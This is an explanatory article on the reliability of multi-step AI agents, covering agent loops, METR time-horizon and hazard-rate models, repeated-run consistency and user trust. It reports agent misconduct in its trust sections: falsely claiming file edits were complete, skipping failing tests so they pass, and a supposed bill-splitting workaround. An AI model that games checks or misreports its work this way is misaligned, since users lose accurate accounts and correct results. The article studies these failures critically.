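# How reliably AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, and what their mistakes do to users' trust

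## What does a user hand over when delegating a task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs, filling in forms or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent takes the actions itself. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps and continues until it judges the task complete. An early paper on the idea, *ReAct* (2022), had a language model reason in words while also looking things up on Wikipedia. Agents are now used in everyday work, above all in programming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which users handed over whole tasks in 39% of their interactions with its coding agent in August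 2025, up from 27% that January.

Handing over whole tasks raises the questions of how dependably agents complete long tasks and how their mistakes affect users' trust. The two are connected because users can adjust their trust only in response to failures they can see.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The software carries out any tool request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message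 and no tool request. Each pass through the loop is a step. A run is all the steps in one attempt at a task, and it can include hundreds of tool calls.

The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, and can impose rules. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the agent must flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or must never submit a claim until the user confirms it. The harness also manages the agent's memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and every step makes the prompt longer. When the prompt passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that. The shorter version may omit details the agent needs later, since nobody can be sure at step 20 which ones it will need at step 90.

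How well an agent performs therefore depends on the model and the harness together, and a harness change that helps one model may be unnecessary for a later one. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers changed the harness to clear the context at intervals. When they ran a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness, it didn't have this tendency and no longer needed the change.

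### An example: settling a team's travel expenses

Suppose a team has come back from a conference, and its manager asks an agent to "settle the team's travel expenses with finance". The agent can open a folder of receipts, the company's travel policy, a blank spreadsheet and the manager's email account. It might finish in about 30 steps.

| Steps | What the agent does | What the request leaves open |
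|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opens the folder, lists the files, reads the travel policy | Which receipts belong to this trip |
| 4–17 | Reads 14 receipts and notes the date, amount, currency and payer | What to do about a figure it cannot read |
| 18–25 | Fills in the spreadsheet and applies the policy | How to class a dinner with a client |
| 26–28 | Checks the totals and corrects what looks wrong | How much checking is enough |
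| 29 | Emails the claim to the finance office | Whether the manager wants to see it first |
| 30 | Tells the manager what it has done | Which doubts and shortcuts to mention |

A task like this can take far more than thirty steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, includes a similar task in which the agent must file a claim using a written policy, receipts in an inbox, a bank account and an expenses website. In one recorded run, the agent was still looking up the employee number and cost centre at step 139.

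The manager hands over the labour in the table's middle column and also the discretion in the right-hand column, which is easier to overlook. That discretion begins with interpreting the request. "Settle" could mean preparing the claim or submitting it, and the manager may not have thought about the difference. Mittal and colleagues regard this kind of gap as unavoidable, because people delegate in short, loosely specified instructions. Writing an instruction that closed every gap would take nearly as long as writing the claim.

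The agent also chooses how to do the task. *CUAWright* (2026) describes another agent that, given the same *OSWorld 2.0* task, wrote two small programs instead of clicking through the emails and bank records one at a time. One opened an email by its subject line, and the other searched the bank's records. Later the agent noticed that the expenses website showed a date range running backwards, from 2 December to 21 November. It worked out that the site was sorting dates as text, noted a display fault and correctly left the claim alone. Changing the dates would have made an accurate claim wrong, and a manager would have had little reason to look for the error.

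The user also hands over the decision about when to stop and ask. In an example from Anthropic, an expenses system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it might pause and offer to fetch the policy before trying again. If it never paused, it would eventually act on a wrong guess, but pausing over every such gap would make it hardly worth using.

Lastly, the agent reports on its own work, and a manager who has not followed the run depends on that report to learn what happened. The agent could truthfully write "All 14 receipts processed and sent to finance" even if it had guessed two amounts it couldn't read.

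Users report many kinds of problems with AI agents besides a lack of skill. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the skill, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They found 6,623 reported failures and sorted them into 23 categories, including ignoring an explicit instruction, doing work outside the task and claiming to have done something it had not. People who post on Reddit are not typical users and tend to write about striking failures, so these numbers don't show how often agents misbehave.

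The manager probably keeps the blame. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation involves more than splitting a task into parts, because it also transfers authority and responsibility and so brings in accountability for the outcome. In the expenses example, authority passes to the agent, which can send email in the manager's name. Accountability is harder to pass on, and the finance office will take any questions about the claim to the manager. A human assistant knows that a careless claim could have consequences for them, and so takes more care from the start. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that nothing equivalent operates inside an AI agent, because the people around the system respond to a failure while the process that chose the action bears no consequences.

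### Capability and reliability

Capability means whether an agent can do a task at all. Researchers usually measure it as average success on a set of test tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, the best scores rose from about 20% in August 2024 to over 90% within eighteen months, according to *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

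Reliability means whether the agent does the task every time, fails in predictable ways and keeps the harm small when it does fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows from engineering fields where failures can kill, and divides reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: if the manager ran the same request again, would the same claim come out?
- Robustness: would the agent cope if the finance office changed its form?
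- Predictability: can the agent recognise a claim that it is likely to get wrong?
- Safety: how bad are its worst errors?

A high average score doesn't guarantee any of these. Imagine two agents that each process nine in ten expense claims correctly. The first makes mistakes only on receipts in foreign currencies, and marks those for review. The second makes mistakes on any kind of receipt and reports success regardless. By the usual measure, they are equally capable. But the manager can handle the foreign receipts personally and leave the rest to the first agent, while the second agent's work needs checking line by line, which uses up much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

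Zhu and colleagues, who reviewed 106 studies of how people interact with agents, similarly write that people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. They even advise designers to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy. That seems too strong for work like an expenses claim, where a recurring error costs money every month until somebody notices the pattern.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

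Trust is a user's belief that the agent will do what the user wants when the user cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the user then does, which might be delegating the task, accepting the result, checking it, overriding it or doing the job alone. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much later research builds, separates the two. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Strictly speaking, they define trust as the attitude rather than the belief, and reliance as the behaviour.

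Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust in an agent, or on their doubts. A manager who trusts the agent may still do a two-receipt expense claim by hand because explaining the task would take longer. A manager with serious doubts may delegate anyway because the deadline is tonight. Lee and See note that workload and users' confidence in their own skill also influence behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone how much people trusted a system.

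Trust is useful when it matches what a system can actually do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. Over-trust exceeds the system's abilities and can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a system in conditions it cannot handle. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust, which they call distrust and recent authors tend to call under-trust, can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. As the example of the two imaginary agents shows, average success is a poor basis for trusting an agent. Calibrated trust has to track the agent's reliability on the task at hand.

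A user's trust in an agent can also be right overall but wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A manager who trusts the expenses agent "fairly well" for everything may trust it too little when it adds up a column and too much when it decides whether a client dinner counts as entertainment.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

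The most widely used way to classify beliefs about an agent comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trustworthiness to three characteristics that can vary independently, and AI agents have already failed on each of them.

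Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a gifted analyst whom nobody would send to meet an important customer. When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, it is a failure of ability. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to enter 50 hotel bills, line by line, into a company's expenses system. Most of its failures came from bills that listed the same item twice with different amounts, such as two lines for hotel tax, or that used item names that did not correspond neatly to the system's 23 categories.

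Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and it includes a match between words and deeds. Mittal and colleagues collected a post from a user whose agent had reported changes to 15 files as complete. The user later found that the agent had not properly updated one of them. The missing change is a small failure of ability. The false report is a mismatch between words and deeds, and it casts doubt on the other 14 files and on whatever the agent reports next.

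Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit to itself. The nearest equivalent in an agent is whether it pursues what the user actually wants. Another user in the same collection asked an agent to make some failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. In the expenses example, the agent might find that the form rejects a hotel bill above the nightly cap, and spread the bill over an extra night. The form would then accept the claim, but the manager wanted one that would also survive an audit.

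Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that people see as acting of its own will, so their terms may not apply to software. Lee and See adapted the three terms for machines, replacing ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it, and whether it is being used accordingly). Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that imperfect training objectives can lead a system to exploit loopholes, with much the same result for the user. For the study of trust, the user's impression matters more than the agent's inner workings. Two people who discover the same false report may treat the agent differently afterwards if one concludes that it is careless and the other that it lies.

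### Why an agent differs from an adviser

Much of the older research on trust in AI concerns systems that give advice, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and leave a person to decide whether to follow it. If the expenses agent only gave advice, it would reply with a list of amounts and a draft email. If it misread a receipt, the manager would have a chance to catch the wrong amount before anyone else saw it.

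An agent removes that pause. Bolin points out that its output includes the changes its tool calls make along the way, as well as its final message. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a basic property of any delegated task. Drafting an email is easy to undo, but sending one, deleting a database or making a financial trade is not, so they argue for tighter limits on authority in such cases. Users seem to feel the difference too. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent that sent an email to a professor without showing it to them first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

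The line between an adviser and an agent is not perfectly sharp. People act on bad advice without checking it, and a harness that asks for approval before every email makes the agent something like an adviser for that action. However, Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. Without an approval check, the manager in the expenses example first hears about the claim at step 30. The finance office received it at step 29 and may already be preparing to pay it, including any mistakes.

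## Why does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent has more chances to go wrong in a long task than in a short one. If one bad step is enough to spoil the result, even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will fail most tasks once they are long enough.

Suppose each step has the same chance p of going right, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and its chance of getting n steps right is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 30-step task, such as the manager's expenses claim, about 74% of the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

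The formula also works in reverse. To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln s / ln p

With p at 0.99, success falls to 50% at 69 steps. With p at 0.999, it takes 693 steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 7 steps | Less than one step |
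| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The gains in accuracy shrink down the table from nine percentage points to less than a tenth of a point, yet each row multiplies the achievable length by about ten, because length depends on how often the agent errs. When errors are rare, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

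Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles its 50% length from 69 steps to 138, though someone who saw only the half-point gain might conclude that further improvement hardly matters. The 50% length can keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy shrink. A model that gets half its steps right has a 50% length of one step. To reach lengths of two, four, eight and 16 steps, its accuracy would have to rise to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

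They also tested models on a task made up of easy steps. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers, then supplied the words one at a time and asked for a running total. Almost all the models got the first addition right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. If the formula held for both, GPT-5's error rate per step would be about a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a short test.

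### Where the formula goes wrong

Real tasks break all three of the formula's assumptions. Most obviously, some steps are harder than others. In the expenses claim, suppose that 29 steps are routine and go right 99.9% of the time, while classifying the client dinner goes right only 80% of the time. The agent would complete the claim 78% of the time, and nearly all the risk would come from the dinner. Adding thirty more routine steps would lower its success rate only to 75%, whereas applying the formula to all 60 steps, using the average accuracy of the first 30, would give 63%.

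Steps also affect each other. An agent that misreads the travel policy at step 3 may misclassify several receipts at steps 18 to 25. Errors that share a cause tend to fall in the same runs, so more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts. One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues found even in their running totals.

The third assumption is that mistakes are permanent. The agent in the expenses example checks its totals at steps 26 to 28, and any error it corrects there no longer spoils the claim. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of success for an agent that checks its work well.

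The number of steps in a task also depends on how the agent does it. An agent that clicks through emails one by one can take many more steps than one that writes a program to search them, as the agent in *CUAWright* did. To compare agents, researchers need a measure of length that doesn't depend on the agent's method.

### Measuring length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Their main statistic, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

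METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from distorting the average. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program usually scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives an equation for the curve that is equivalent to:

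chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

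A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The contractors had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The tasks are also much tidier than most office work.

METR also counts only work that people could not easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so 14 unrelated receipts are a short task done 14 times. The manager still needs all 14 to be right, so the p^n formula is still relevant to the expense claim even if METR would count it as a short task.

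### How long are the horizons now?

Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* listed a 50% horizon of under four minutes for the original GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

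As horizons have grown, they have become harder to measure. By March 2026, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The November update added much longer tasks, so the warning applies to the older suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), though Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

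The estimates of how long tasks take people are also imprecise. METR calculated that about 80% of its estimated task lengths fall within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the horizon of any particular model.

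### A constant risk of failure

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but most people want an agent that works nearly every time. Estimating how long a task an agent could handle that reliably requires knowing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses methods that statisticians developed to study how long people live and how long machines last. These methods measure the hazard rate, which here is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that longer tasks fail more often because each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate for each minute the task would take a human. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps.

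If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task (a constant hazard), its chance of success has a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on, since it has to get through both days without failing.

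The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord checked the first prediction against METR's measurements for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was about a quarter, which was close to the prediction given how noisy the data were.

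Ord took the constant-hazard model's good fit to agents' results as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that an agent must get every part right, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model fit people's results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have put their success rate at about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

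### A hazard rate that falls

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who replaced the constant hazard with a slightly more flexible model, the Weibull distribution. For an agent whose 50% horizon is T, its formula for success on a task of length t is:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

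The number k describes how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a statistical model with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it. He also noted that k had changed little as AI models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but their hazard fell in much the same way as the task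 went on.

The table shows what these values would mean for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard falls over time, an agent succeeds more often at tasks longer than its 50% horizon than it would with a constant hazard, and less often at shorter ones. Most users who want dependable results will care about the shorter tasks, where the difference becomes very large. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed at least 99% of the time at tasks of up to about 9 minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit would be about half a minute.

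This also affects how long users might have to wait for dependable agents. If k is 1, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach any given length a little under two years after the 50% horizon did. If k is 0.6, the gap is about ten doublings, or three years. Both figures assume that k and the pace of improvement stay the same.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

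The half-minute estimate is uncertain because it depends on the choice of curve. Ord says METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes, where the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. At that ratio, half a minute on the Weibull would be about ten minutes on METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he doesn't think the data are enough to choose between them.

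METR reached much the same conclusion in its March note. It fitted several curves and tested how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. A version of its usual curve that gave every model the same slope did best. The Weibull and most of the other variants did about equally well.

The note also shows how much the choice of curve matters. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, so it overestimated success on long tasks, and removing those failures let it drop more steeply.

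METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Faulty tasks could also distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent will appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, but users could not work out from that growth rate how long those horizons are today.

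### How a mix of easy and hard tasks lowers the hazard

A falling hazard may mean that agents become steadier as they work through a task. It could also arise without any change in their behaviour, because some tasks are harder than others.

If half the tasks in a set are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance, the average hazard (the chance that a run still going fails at the next step) starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 12% of those on hard tasks. Easy tasks now make up 87% of the remaining runs, so the average hazard has dropped to about 2.2%. It dropped because most of the runs on hard tasks had already failed, not because the agent improved.

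Mixing easy and hard tasks also changes how success depends on length. With a constant hazard of 5.5% per step, an agent would complete 100 steps about 0.3% of the time. In the mixed set it does so 18% of the time, almost always on easy tasks. Ord wrote in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if tasks differ in difficulty per minute, the hazard could be constant within each task even though the average across all tasks falls.

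METR's data suggest that tasks differ widely in how likely an agent is to complete them. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs on the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

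Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. For 83% of model-task pairs, either all the runs succeeded or all of them failed. They calculated that this share would be only about 60% if the runs were independent and a model's chance of success on a task depended only on how long the task takes a human.

These results complicate the idea that long tasks fail because small slips pile up. An agent that slips at random should succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, so one that fails every time has more likely met something it cannot do. A longer task is more likely to contain such an obstacle, so the success rate would still fall with length and could follow exactly the same curve. The p in that curve would then be the chance that a step is within the agent's abilities, and the random variation would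 come from the choice of task instead of from each run.

If an agent fails because of a random slip, trying again may well work. But if it cannot read a faded receipt, it will probably fail again, and the manager would do better to type in that amount by hand.

### What pass-or-fail results cannot show

To measure a hazard rate directly, a researcher would take the runs still going well after an hour and count how many went wrong in the next ten minutes. METR's data do not allow this because they record whether each run failed, but not when. Hamilton and Ord instead inferred the hazard by comparing success rates on shorter and longer tasks.

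The comparison works only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is about as risky as a one-hour task. But long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways, and a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning optimisation tasks, at which that model was unusually good.

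The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the models' results, and found that it barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose again for longer ones. They conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of failure per minute of human work.

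The lower k for people could mean that they are better than agents at correcting their mistakes, as Ord suggested when he first noticed the difference, but some or all of the gap may come from pooling the data. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model, while the human results combine people of different ability. Combining strong and weak workers makes the hazard fall for the same reason that combining easy and hard tasks does.

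The hazard estimated from METR's data could fall even while agents become more error-prone during each run. Sinha and colleagues checked every answer in their running-total experiment and found that accuracy declined from turn to turn.

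## How reliable are current agents on long or repeated work?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, and it does not show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again, or what happens to a document that an AI model edits repeatedly. To study these questions, researchers have run identical tasks several times and passed documents through long chains of edits.

### Succeeding every time

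Pass^k, a measure designed for repeated work, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs such as changing a flight booking. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The pass^k for the whole test is the average of p^k over all the tasks.

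Two agents can have the same average success rate of 80% but differ in consistency. One might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | 80% chance on every task | Always completes 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least 1 of 8 attempts succeeds (pass@8) | Over 99.99% | 80% |

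The last row, a common measure of capability, reverses the ranking. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that passes. It is a poor measure for expenses claims, because the finance office normally receives only one attempt.

The second agent's advantage depends on the tasks being repeated. If the manager handed over eight different tasks chosen at random, either agent would complete all eight about 17% of the time. But the second agent fails predictably, so a manager can learn which tasks not to give it, while experience with the first agent would not show which task it will fail next.

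Real agents fall between these two extremes, as GPT-5 did when METR ran it several times on the same tasks.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University. It divides reliability into four parts (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and assesses them with twelve measures. The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

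Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that its team updates, scores 15 agents. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reran the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with faults such as failed tool calls. It also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the agents, where 1 is perfect.

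| Part | What the team measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on every run | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Same cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Predictability | Confidence matches average success | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Both together | 0.43 | 0.84 |
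| Robustness | Copes with faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Copes with changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Copes with reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety | Keeps to the rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Limits harm when it breaks them | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The first row shows consistency, averaged over all tasks. Each task scores (2q − 1)², where q is the share of its five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a zero, so its consistency scores were too low.

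With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task will end differently is five eighths of the difference between an agent's score and 1. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, so running a task again would change the result about one time in ten. For the least consistent agent, the result would change more than one time in four.

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a test of coding agents, in which Liu and Han compared seven models in three harnesses. When they reran a set of hard tasks without changing anything, a median of 13% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. Swapping one harness for another also flipped 13%. If someone tries two harnesses once each and gets different results, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

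Everyday use may be less consistent than the Princeton scores suggest, because the team turned off random word choice, by setting the temperature to zero, in models that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the computers running the model. An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing. The least accurate agent completed only 17% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for giving the same result, because it failed most of them every time.

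All 15 agents coped better with tool faults introduced on purpose than with reworded instructions. The scores compare an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions with its normal accuracy. The tracker's top-ranked agent scored 1 for faults but 0.84 for rewording, which means it lost about 16% of its usual successes when the instructions were reworded. In the expenses example, the manager could get a worse result by asking the agent to "sort out" the claim one month instead of "settle" it.

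### Do agents know when they are wrong?

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if it could warn the user when it was likely to fail. The Princeton team tested agents for calibration, which is whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate overall, and discrimination, which is whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating its correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 80 of 100 expenses claims correctly and reports 80% confidence in every one. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a manager find the 20 claims it got wrong.

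Calibration has improved a great deal. The best agent in the tracker scored 0.93, meaning its confidence differed from its success rate by about seven percentage points on average. Discrimination, which measures how often an agent rated its confidence higher for a success than for a failure, has improved much less. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best agent scored 0.75, and the most accurate agent only 0.54.

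The results also depended on the benchmark. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were badly overconfident, and for most models, excluding the tasks with the lowest confidence ratings would hardly have raised the success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' ratings were of some use, but newer models were generally no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. Unusually, Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

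These ratings came from a simple question at the end of each run. The team argues that this is the only method open to people who use leading models through their standard interfaces.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The Princeton team concludes that agents' reliability improved only slightly over two years in which their capability rose rapidly. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

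Comparing those two ranges exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. Weak agents already have high reliability scores, since they can fail consistently and most of them cope well with faults. A fairer comparison is how much the gap to a perfect score has shrunk. The lowest reliability score is 0.31 short of 1, and the best agent's is 0.13 short, so that gap has shrunk by more than half. The gap for accuracy has shrunk by about three quarters, so reliability still lags.

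However, part of the gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between an agent's confidence and the actual result. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every task would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The three most accurate agents completed 79% to 80% of their tasks and scored 0.80 or 0.81 for predictability, barely better than if they had always reported 100% confidence. The top-ranked agent completed fewer tasks, 75%, but scored 0.84.

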